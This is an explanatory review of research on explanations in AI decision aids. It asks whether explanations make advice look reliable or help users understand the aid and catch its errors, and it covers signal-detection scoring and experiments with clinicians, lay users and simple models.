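# Explanations in AI decision support as signals of reliability and as aids to understanding

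## What a decision aid tells its user, and how the use of its advice is scored

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends an answer or an action to a person, who makes the final decision. Doctors use such aids to read scans, and military operators use them to choose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Many modern aids are AI systems whose workings the user cannot inspect, so designers often add a numerical estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be right, a reason for it, or both.

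An emergency doctor is leaning towards bronchitis in a patient with a cough. A decision aid reads the chest X-ray and recommends a diagnosis of pneumonia, with a confidence score of 88% and a coloured box around a pale patch in one lung. The doctor changes her mind. Perhaps the box drew her eye to a patch she had missed, and she judged for herself that it was pneumonia. Perhaps she has seen enough of these boxes to know what the aid picks up on and where it tends to go wrong, and this looks like a case it handles well. Or perhaps the box just made the aid seem competent, much as the 88% did. Her decision is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show whether the explanation helped her understand the aid or just made it look reliable. The difference matters only when the aid is wrong.

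Reliability is how often the aid's advice is correct, overall or for a given kind of case. Reliability information is what the user learns about this from an accuracy figure, a track record or a confidence score. A confidence score is the aid's own estimate of the chance that its advice is correct in a particular case. An explanation is information offered as the reason for a piece of advice, such as highlighted features (the box), similar past cases, calculations or a written rationale. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. If the diagnosis was based on a marking at the edge of the film, the box around the patch is unfaithful, however sensible it looks.

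Understanding here means knowing how the aid works well enough to predict what it will recommend and when it will be wrong. Verification means checking whether a particular piece of advice is correct. The doctor can verify the pneumonia diagnosis by examining the patch closely, without knowing anything about the aid. Some researchers argue that explanations help only by letting users verify advice.

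In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the explainable-AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) accept that explanation is partly meant to persuade, but say that persuasion should come only from understanding how the AI works and what mistakes it can make. Nothing guarantees that it will. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with an aid. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. These counts don't show why the results differed. An explanation that simply makes people agree with the aid more often will improve their performance if the aid is good and worsen it if the aid is poor.

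### Performance, process and purpose

The standard account of why people rely on machines is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). It defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, in this case following the aid's advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a system and still lack the time to switch it on.

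Users can rely on advice wrongly by accepting it when it is wrong, called misuse, or by rejecting it when it is correct, called disuse. Lee and See give examples of both from older kinds of automation. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

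Lee and See give three bases for the attitude of trust. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it does it. Process is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended (using an aid built for adult X-rays on a child would not be). Reliability information, such as the doctor's 88%, addresses performance because it is about how often advice like this turns out right. Explanations, such as the box, address process because they are about how the aid arrived at its advice.

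Lee and See point out that people infer one basis from another, which makes it hard to say what an explanation does. Someone who understands the process can estimate the performance, and someone who has seen good performance may suppose that the process is sound. An explanation can therefore properly change what a user believes about reliability, but the inference is only as good as the user's understanding of the process. A doctor who studies the box and a doctor who merely notices it may both conclude that the aid is reliable, but only the first has learned anything that would help her reject a bad recommendation.

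Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "transparency" to mean how well a display shows what an aid is doing, why, and what result is expected. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sorts this information into three levels. Its model, usually called SAT, adapts an earlier account in which people keep track of a changing situation by perceiving its elements, comprehending them and projecting what will happen next.

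- Level 1 covers the aid's current state, its goals and intentions, and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints on it.
- Level 3 covers projected outcomes, including the likelihood of success or failure and the uncertainty of the projection.

In an aid that plans missions for several uncrewed vehicles, a line on a map showing the proposed route is Level 1. For Level 2, Chen and colleagues describe a display in which bigger icons mark the vehicles that would arrive soonest and more or less opaque icons show how well each vehicle fits the task. An operator can then quickly see why the aid did not choose the nearest vehicle. An estimate of the chance that the mission succeeds is Level 3. The levels need not build on each other. An operator in a hurry may want only the proposed action (Level 1) and its likely outcome (Level 3), without the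 reasoning.

The SAT levels don't cleanly separate explanation from reliability information. Level 2 is mostly explanation. Level 3 includes reliability and the likelihood of error, and Chen and colleagues list the history of past performance under both levels. An experiment that compares a sparse display with one offering all three levels may therefore change both kinds of information, and a benefit could come from either. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) varied transparency and confidence separately in a vehicle-selection task. They acknowledge that confidence overlaps with Level 3, but treat it as distinct because it concerns statistical uncertainty and gives no insight into the aid's inner workings.

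### Scoring the use of advice

Asking users whether they trust a decision aid more once it explains itself is not a good test of the explanation, because more trust is not the goal. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, since a clear view of an unreliable system should lower it.

Trust ratings can also change when decisions do not. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with a conversational aid that presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format affected how much the doctors said they trusted the aid, with highlighted text rated highest, but had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. The aid's reliability did have a significant effect, though accuracy changed only from 95.5% to 97.5%. Accuracy was so high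 that no format could have improved it much, so the null result is weak evidence that format doesn't matter for accuracy, but the difference in trust remains. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and concluded more generally that a user can report high trust in a system without being good at deciding when to follow it.

Overall accuracy is a better measure than trust, but it can hide opposite effects. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases, first alone and then with AI advice. Their average accuracy increased only from 63% to 65%, but it rose by 3% when the advice was correct and fell by 7% when it was wrong.

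So the scoring must treat correct and wrong advice separately. Signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well an observer tells a signal from noise, does this by treating correct advice as the signal. Accepting correct advice is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss (disuse). Accepting wrong advice is a false alarm (misuse), and rejecting it is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of correct advice the user accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice the user accepts.

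Now imagine that each recommendation leaves the user with some impression of how sound it is. Correct advice tends to make a better impression than wrong advice, but the two bell curves of impressions overlap. The user accepts whatever falls above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. It captures how well the user tells correct advice from wrong. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and it captures the user's general readiness to agree. The formulas are

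d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the user accepts wrong advice as readily as correct advice. A negative c means a lean towards agreeing, and a positive c a lean towards rejecting. Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, researchers adjust extreme rates slightly. Tatasciore and colleagues, for example, replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases of that kind, so a user who rejects all of 25 wrong recommendations gets F = 0.02.

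To illustrate the two numbers, suppose an aid advises on 100 cases and is correct on 75. Each case has only two possible answers, so a user who rejects wrong advice always gets the right one. (With more options, a user can replace a wrong answer with another wrong one, an outcome that Chen and colleagues list separately.) Display A shows only the recommendation. Displays B and C each add a different kind of explanation.

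| Display | Correct advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | Right decisions (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 75 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| B | 69 | 16 | 78 | 1.05 | −0.88 |
| C | 69 | 5 | 89 | 2.25 | −0.28 |

For Display A, H is 60/75 = 0.80 and F is 10/25 = 0.40. The corresponding z values, 0.842 and −0.253, give a d′ of 1.095 and a c of −0.29. The user's 75 right decisions are the 60 hits plus 15 rejections of wrong recommendations.

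With Display B, the user accepts nine more correct recommendations and six more wrong ones. Accuracy rises by three, but d′ stays the same or falls slightly, so the user has only become more willing to agree. With Display C, the user also accepts nine more correct recommendations, but five fewer wrong ones. This doubles d′ and leaves c unchanged, so the user has become better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would report that both explanations helped.

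If the user's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, Display B beats Display A only when the aid is correct in more than two thirds of cases. With an aid that is correct half the time, B would give 64 right decisions in 100 and A would give 70. Display C beats A at any level of reliability. With the d′ of Display A and an aid that is correct in 75% of cases, persuading the user to agree more readily can give at most about 79 right decisions in 100. To reach 89, the user has to get better at spotting bad advice.

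Another measure is complementary performance, which means that the person and the aid together do better than either would alone. In the experiments summarised in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), people with AI did better on average than people alone, but often did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In the example, the user scores 75 with Display A, which only matches what the aid would score by itself. With Display B the user scores 78, which counts as complementary performance if the user would score below 78 unaided, even though Display B doesn't improve the user's ability to tell good advice from bad.

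Counting acceptances still has a weakness, because a doctor who had already settled on pneumonia will "accept" a recommendation of pneumonia without being influenced by it. Raees and Papangelis describe a common remedy, recording the user's answer before showing the advice. Researchers can then measure how often people who were initially wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right keep their answer despite wrong advice. Ten of the 22 studies in their review score reliance this way. Another ten use the simpler count of wrong advice accepted and correct advice rejected, and two score whether the technology's influence did good or harm.

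The choice of method changes the results a good deal. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes, and examined cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was correct and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, a clear lean towards rejecting. This c is not comparable with one computed over all cases, because cases where the person already agreed with the AI push the score towards acceptance. Four of the datasets included versions in which the AI also explained its answers, and Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in either d′ or c for these.

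Experimenters can use the two scores to test how adding an explanation affects people's use of advice. If people accept more of both the right and the wrong advice, the explanation has worked as a signal of reliability, even if they say that they understand the aid better. If d′ rises, they have become better at telling right advice from wrong, which suggests understanding or verification. Finding out which requires another measure, such as asking users to predict what the aid will recommend next. A confidence score that runs lower on wrong advice can also raise d′ without an explanation, so when an aid supplies both a score and an explanation, the fair comparison is with a display that already shows the score.

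## How an explanation makes its source look reliable

When a person explains something, the listener learns about the speaker as well as the subject. Suppose an emergency doctor shows a colleague an X-ray, and he says that the patient has pneumonia because a patch on the lung blurs the outline of the heart, as an infection there would. The blurred outline is evidence of pneumonia, if she can see it and knows what it means. The explanation also makes him sound like someone who can read an X-ray, so she trusts his opinion more.

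A doctor who believes a speaker because he sounds competent is responding to a signal. She hears a plausible reason, infers that he probably knows his subject, and becomes more confident in what he said. She can do this without checking or even understanding the reason. She makes the same inference about a machine when she glances at the coloured box on an AI aid's X-ray and considers the aid more reliable.

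Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, point out that most research on explanation has studied how it affects belief in the thing explained and has neglected how it affects the listener's view of the explainer. If an explanation makes the explainer look reliable, it should also affect belief in other things the explainer says. Tešić and Hahn cite a 2016 study by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, which found that the more detailed a person's explanation of one fact was, the more willing others were to defer to that person on related questions.

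### When a good explanation should raise belief

Suppose a listener knows that half of all advisers are reliable but can't tell which. Reliable advisers are right 90% of the time, and the others are right 50% of the time. Before hearing any explanation, the listener should put the probability that a piece of advice is right at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

Now suppose that reliable advisers give a good-looking explanation 80% of the time and the others 40%, whether or not the particular advice is correct. The listener gets a good-looking one. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

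P(reliable | good explanation) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

P(advice correct | good explanation) ≈ 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.5 ≈ 0.77

The listener's belief in the advice has risen by seven points only because the explanation looked good. One that looked poor would have lowered the probability that the adviser is reliable to 0.25 and belief in the advice to 0.60.

It is reasonable to take a good explanation as a sign of reliability here, but the rise in belief depends entirely on the gap between 80% and 40%. If both kinds of adviser explain equally well, the probability of a reliable adviser stays at 0.5 and belief stays at 0.70. This can easily happen with software, because a designer can attach a tidy explanation to every output of a poor system. A user who still assumes the 80% and 40% figures will then become more mistaken with each case. After five good-looking explanations,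 the user would be 97% sure that the system was reliable and would believe its advice with probability 0.89, even if it was right only half the time.

A user who already knows how reliable the aid is learns less from the signal. If she knows her adviser is one of the reliable ones, a good-looking explanation leaves her belief at 0.90, because in this example a reliable adviser explains wrong advice just as well as correct advice. Explanations would help her only if they looked worse when the advice was wrong. Suppose an aid gives a good-looking explanation with 80% of its correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice. A user who accepts only the well-explained advice then has a d′ of 1.10, as with Display A. If the two percentages were equal, her d′ would be zero. The look of an explanation is therefore informative only where it varies with correctness, either because better advisers explain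 better or because one adviser explains correct advice better than wrong advice.

### Five experiments with human explainers

Tešić and Hahn ran five experiments to test whether people make this inference. Each experiment used the same five topics: how the Black Death ended, why China's population grew under the one-child policy, how medical workers catch Ebola, how Switzerland stayed neutral in the Second World War, and how vaccines build immunity. Every participant read a claim on each topic, for example that the Black Death subsided mostly through quarantines. Some also read a few sentences of explanation. The explanation for the Black Death claim was that people avoided the infected, stayed at home when they could and, if rich, fled to the country. Participants then rated their confidence in each claim from 0% to 100%.

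| Experiment | Participants | Speaker | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | None | 58.9 | 70.0 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 52 | A person in a dialogue | 51.0 | 61.7 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 121 (half rated confidence) | A person in a dialogue | 53.8 | 69.6 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 161 in all | Novice | 48.5 | 60.5 | 12.0 |
| 4 | | Expert | 67.3 | 73.3 | 6.0 |
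| 5 | 959 in all | Novice | 49.0 | 60.3 | 11.3 |
| 5 | | Expert | 64.8 | 70.0 | 5.2 |

Experiment 1 named no speaker and confirmed that an explanation makes a claim more believable. In Experiment 2, the claims came up in conversation, and participants also rated how reliable the speaker was as a source on the topic. The average rating was 58.4% with an explanation and 45.0% without one. Tešić and Hahn then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Perceived reliability accounted for about 90% of the association between explanation and confidence. After they controlled for perceived reliability, the explanation had no detectable effect on confidence.

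Participants who rated both the claim and the speaker might just have given the same number twice, so in Experiment 3 each person rated only one. Both ratings still rose, with perceived reliability going from 52.5% to 62.7%.

The 90% figure probably overstates the signal. It comes from 52 people, and the analysis does not show which way the influence ran. People convinced by the content may rate the speaker as reliable because he now seems right. In Experiment 3, some people seemed to judge the speaker by his claim. Of the 30 who rated him on the vaccine topic without seeing an explanation, 11 wrote that the claim matched what they already knew, and those 11 rated his reliability at 86% on average.

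Experiments 4 and 5 partly address this problem by varying who made the claim. The Black Death claim came from either a senior researcher at a global health institute or a high-school student, and the vaccine claim from either an immunologist or a subway operator. Participants believed the experts more, so what people think of a speaker does affect how much they believe the claim. An explanation raised confidence about twice as much when the speaker was a novice as when the speaker was an expert. This difference was statistically significant in Experiment 5, with about 240 people per group, but not in Experiment 4, with about 40.

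The Bayesian example shows the same pattern. A listener who starts out 90% sure that the adviser is reliable goes only from 0.86 to 0.88 on seeing a good explanation, because there was little doubt to remove. Tešić and Hahn conjecture that an existing formal model of source reliability could produce this result if it were extended to cover explanations. Higher initial confidence does not by itself explain the smaller rise for experts. Evidence of a fixed strength that raised belief in the novice's claim from 49% to 60% would have raised belief in the expert's claim from 65% to about 74%, but the explanation raised it only to 70%.

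In Experiment 5, a novice who explained a claim was almost as believable as an expert who didn't (60% versus 65%). If the same holds for decision aids, explanations could largely hide the difference between a mediocre aid and a good one. But all the explainers were human, and all their explanations were good, with ratings between 5.1 and 6.4 out of 7 in an earlier study. The experiments also didn't compare true claims with false ones, so they can't show whether explanations helped people tell them apart.

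Other features of an explanation can affect belief even when they add nothing to its substance. Tešić and Hahn recall a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, in which non-experts found bad explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience. They think the neuroscience may have suggested an expert source. Manner also mattered in an early experiment by Khemlani, Gartenberg and colleagues, *Uncertainty can increase explanatory credibility*, in which 38 students listened to recorded explanations from a humanoid robot. The students accepted 75% of the explanations when the robot furrowed its brow and called the problem tough, but 63% of the same explanations when it looked and sounded sure. The researchers guessed that hesitation made the robot seem to have thought harder. The result only just reached significance, and it runs against the usual assumption that a confident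 speaker is more persuasive. But since the content was identical, only the students' impression of the robot can have made the difference.

### Explained advice from an AI system

The main evidence on AI advice comes from older and much weaker systems than today's. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was a text classifier about as accurate as an unaided person. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for reviews and a short written argument for LSAT questions. Each condition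 had about 100 people.

The explanations did not make people significantly more accurate on any task. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI, Marvin, alone scored 84%. People scored 89% when they saw Marvin's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when the display also highlighted the words that favoured the recommendation. People working with Marvin were therefore more accurate than either alone, even without explanations.

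The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of Marvin's answer made people more accurate when Marvin was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Beer reviews had only two possible answers, so people must have accepted more of both the correct and the wrong advice, as the user of Display B did. On book reviews, however, when Marvin was wrong, people who saw the explanation did 5% better than those who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suspect that Marvin's mistakes on this task were obvious to most people, who then learned to discount its advice. About 30% of the book-review participants whose comments they analysed said they mostly ignored Marvin, compared with 11% on the LSAT.

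The abstract says that explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations regardless of their correctness. This fits the results for beer reviews and the LSAT, but it is too strong overall because book reviews were an exception and there was no significance test for the split between right and wrong advice.

It is harder to say whether signalling caused the extra acceptance. The participants already had good information about Marvin's reliability, since they saw a confidence score for each case and learned the correct answer after each decision. One beer-review participant, after several mistakes, "just switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time". The Bayesian example implies that people with this much information should have gained little from a good-looking explanation unless the explanations looked better when Marvin was right. The researchers prevented this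 on the LSAT by writing a supporting argument for every answer option, correct or not, and keeping the tone and length the same. Participants could therefore learn something from an argument only by following its logic.

The results may also have a simpler cause. Someone who sees only the favourable words highlighted in a mixed beer review may conclude that the review is favourable, without forming any opinion of Marvin. When Marvin's confidence was low, participants who saw highlights for both answers agreed with it less often than those who saw highlights only for its own answer. So the content of the highlights mattered, as well as their presence. Bansal and colleagues measured accuracy, agreement and how useful participants found the help, but they didn't ask how competent participants thought Marvin was.

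Later papers have treated the signalling interpretation as an established finding. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should stop trying to explain opaque models to their users. In support, it says that a 2021 study found that people interpret explanations as "a general signal of competence". The phrase comes from the introduction of *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), where it describes what "some studies" have shown, not the paper's own results. The only study cited there is the one by Bansal and colleagues.

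Buçinca and colleagues' own experiment compared ways of making people think before they accept AI advice, using a task in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. It could not have tested the idea, because every group that received AI advice also received an explanation, so the effect of the explanation could not be separated from the effect of the advice. When the AI was wrong, people with ordinary explained advice did worse than people with no AI, but unexplained advice might have misled them just as much.

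### Empty, invented and mismatched explanations

A better test of signalling is to remove the explanation's content. If people respond to the mere presence of an explanation, an empty one should work about as well as a real one. A 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues tested this with "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a justification but convey no information. According to *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), these affected trust about as much as real explanations did. One-sided evidence can't easily explain this result, because the placebic explanations contained no evidence. However, the result concerns trust and doesn't show whether the explanations affected people's decisions.

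An explanation's length may also make its source look reliable. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects people's judgement of their own abilities, describes a study in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling which were correct.

Spillner and colleagues tested explanations that were fluent but invented. They asked 80 people to judge whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last, and then showed them the predictions of an AI that was right half the time. For 40 participants, each prediction came with a paragraph written by ChatGPT. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT to write as if that line had mattered most.

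The invented explanations made no measurable difference to reliance. When the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, people in both groups switched to its answer only 8% of the time on average. Seven people with explanations and ten without them switched at least once. The researchers found no statistically significant difference, although the abstract presents this as fewer people following the AI. People in both groups switched so rarely that the experiment could hardly have detected an effect in either direction. Participants had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

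However, the median trust score was slightly higher with explanations (−0.22) than without (−0.55) on a scale from −2 to 2, though only 31 people filled in the questionnaire. If the difference is real, it is the change in attitudes we would expect from signalling, but it had no visible effect on decisions.

Bad explanations lowered agreement with an AI in an experiment reported in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020). Participants answered yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether the person had cut an orange on a plate. One group worked without AI. The others saw the AI's answer, which was correct for 16 of the 20 questions, either alone, with its real explanation, or with an explanation taken from a different question. The explanations marked the relevant parts of the video and listed the actions and objects the AI had detected there.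 People who saw the mismatched explanations agreed with the AI less, and did worse on the task, than people who saw real explanations or the AI's answer alone. This went against a possibility the researchers had considered beforehand, that any explanation might impress people because extra detail can look convincing.

This rules out the simplest version of signalling, in which any explanation makes an aid look better. People must have read enough to notice that something was wrong. But noticing it couldn't help them find the AI's mistakes, because its correct answers also came with mismatched explanations. In the Bayesian example, a poor explanation lowers belief from 0.70 to 0.60 whether the advice is right or wrong, and with an AI that is right 80% of the time, general distrust lowers accuracy.

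Nourani and colleagues also describe their own earlier experiment, which measured perceived accuracy directly in an image-labelling task. People who saw nonsensical explanations underestimated the system's accuracy compared with people who saw sensible explanations or none. This measure is the closest AI equivalent to Tešić and Hahn's question about the speaker's reliability.

Participants in the cooking experiment could play the marked part of a video and see that there was no orange in it. Participants in the Eurovision experiment had no such way to check the explanations, and most of those who commented on them found them at least somewhat plausible. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the upbeat tempo, which was a clue that they were invented, because participants knew that the AI was supposed to have only the artist, the country and the lyrics. None of the participants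 pointed this out.

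## How an explanation helps the user understand the system

An explanation can also teach the user something about the aid that holds beyond the current case. Suppose the makers of the emergency doctor's aid trained it on X-rays from a hospital where staff X-rayed the sickest patients in bed and marked those images "portable". Many of these patients had pneumonia, so the aid treats the mark as evidence of pneumonia. The doctor could learn this from the coloured boxes and stop trusting the aid on bedside X-rays, but five things have to happen first.

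- The explanation is faithful. The box has to land on the mark. If the software draws boxes around the lungs whatever produced the output, she has nothing to learn from.
- She takes it in. On a busy shift she may read the diagnosis and skip the box, or miss it on a crowded display.
- She forms a correct picture of how the aid works. Each box concerns one film, and she has to work out that the mark matters on all of them. She might decide instead that the aid is picking up something in the shoulder.
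- She predicts where the aid will fail. She has to realise that the mark is no evidence about the lungs, so the aid will find too much pneumonia in bedside patients whose lungs are clear. This takes medical knowledge that no box contains.
- She relies on the aid selectively, overriding it on those films and still accepting its good advice on others. She may instead defer to it despite her doubts, or give up on it altogether.

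If each of these happened 80% of the time once the earlier ones had, all five would happen only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Faithful and readable explanations

Only the model itself is certain to be a faithful explanation. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) note that the exposed workings of a simple model explain it completely, but that so much detail can overwhelm people. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure approximates the model in simpler terms. One popular method, LIME, fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour on inputs similar to one case and reports the weights. Another, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the input features.

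An explanation can divide credit correctly among the inputs and still mislead the user. Suppose an aid outputs 1 ("infected") when a patient has exactly one of two signs, A and B, and 0 otherwise. Each sign occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other, so the average output is 0.5. For a patient with A but not B, the output is 1, and SHAP credits 0.25 of the difference from the average to the presence of A and 0.25 to the absence of B. For a patient with both signs, the output is 0, and A's share is −0.25. In both cases the shares sum to the difference between the output and the average, but a user who concluded from the first patient that A indicates infection would be wrong about the second.

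If a model uses only two signs, a user might work out its rule after a few patients, but deep learning models combine far more features. *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023), a blog report of a workshop talk, argues that a SHAP score for such a model is an average over billions of terms and can't be reduced to anything meaningful. SHAP provably works for models that add up the separate effects of their features, but people can understand those models without it.

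### Measuring understanding

Researchers can ask users whether they understand an aid, have them predict its output, or have them predict its errors. Asking is easy, but it measures only how well users feel they understand. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that a satisfying sense of understanding is a poor sign of actual understanding, because hindsight and overconfidence can also produce it. In the same year, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". People rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, and lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. Users who glance at an aid's explanation rarely have to explain the aid themselves, so their sense of understanding usually goes uncorrected.

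Predicting the output is a harder test, and Mueller and colleagues consider it a promising way to study how users picture an AI, if interviews follow. But a good aid is usually right, so a person who knows the subject can predict most of its output without understanding how the aid works. Predicting the aid's errors comes closest to what the doctor needs.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether success at predicting an AI's answers carries over to making decisions. They showed people 24 plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of each plate exceeded a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either four pictures of plates it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people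 predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them received the AI's advice with each kind of explanation in turn.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Judged correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judged correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this AI after predicting it | 62% | 38% |
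| Preferred this AI after using its advice | 37% | 63% |

People did equally well on the prediction task with both kinds of explanation, but they caught many more of the AI's errors with the pictures. Calculated from the averages, d′ was about 1.10 for the pictures and 0.83 for the ingredients. After using the explanations for real decisions, people still preferred the ingredient list, even though they caught fewer errors with it. Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort, because people have to study the explanations to predict the AI but can skip them and take its advice when judging a plate of food. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

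Participants in the prediction task could see the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and always predicting that the AI would be right. Even the 64% is below that. When the explanation contained mistakes, people predicted the AI's answer correctly only about 40% of the time. So neither explanation can have helped them understand the AI much. Those who caught errors in the decision task may simply have checked the answer in front of them, for example by noticing that the pictures beside a plate of churros showed sweet potato fries.

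Self-reports alone would not have shown these findings. On a five-point scale, people who received explanations rated their understanding of the AI's recommendations at 3.84, compared with 3.67 for people who saw only the advice. The ratings did not differ between the picture explanations and the ingredient list.

### A model with nothing hidden

If understanding a model protects people from its bad advice, it should do so when the model is simple enough to read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, four experiments in which 3,800 people, most of them helped by a model, estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum of either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and only some participants could see the weights. Both versions gave the same rounded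 prediction for all but one apartment, so almost the only difference between the groups given a model was what they could see of it.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw a two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing the predictions. However, on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with its weights hidden. They would have done better to follow it more closely, since the model was more accurate than they were on average.

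The last apartment tested whether people would notice a mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. People who saw these weights could have spotted the problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't see them. They also made larger errors on a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, where people with no model did better than those who had one. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to the US median, gave similar results.

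Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. The weights might have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, or people who could predict the model well might have stuck near its inflated price because they had just written it down themselves. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they heard of the model, and seeing the weights then did neither harm nor good. The researchers measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's prediction, as a share of the distance between the two, and found no significant difference between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one.

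The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction. Seeing the weights still made people worse at correcting the inflated prices, so the guessing cannot have been the whole cause. Some participants also saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For them the harm largely disappeared, which fits the idea that the weights had distracted the others. But this experiment used only the two-feature model, and two numbers are unlikely to distract people much. Perhaps seeing the calculation also makes its result look justified, and the warning would have helped in that case too.

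The researchers saw from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed apartments to exploit this. They could predict the model's errors because they understood it, were looking for errors and had time to look, whereas participants were busy pricing apartments. Users might do better if they learned about a model before they needed it. In a ship-navigation study, describing the algorithm beforehand was linked to better use of its advice.

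### What the user has to know already

A user who understands how a decision aid reaches its answers can spot bad ones and make better decisions, but only if the user also knows how to reach a good answer. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) draws on an earlier framework that separates how a model decides from how one ought to decide the case. Feature weights describe only how the model decides. If they show that a model added $350,000 to a house's price for a third bathroom, then to object, the user needs some idea of what a third bathroom is worth.

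Even a user who knows both can miss an error. The apartment model accounted for 82% of the variation in prices, and much of the rest presumably came from things not in the listing. If a fire has gutted the kitchen, the model's price will be far too high even though every weight is sensible. Understanding the model therefore helps with errors that come from a bad rule if the user knows a better one, but it helps with errors that come from missing facts only if the user happens to know those facts.

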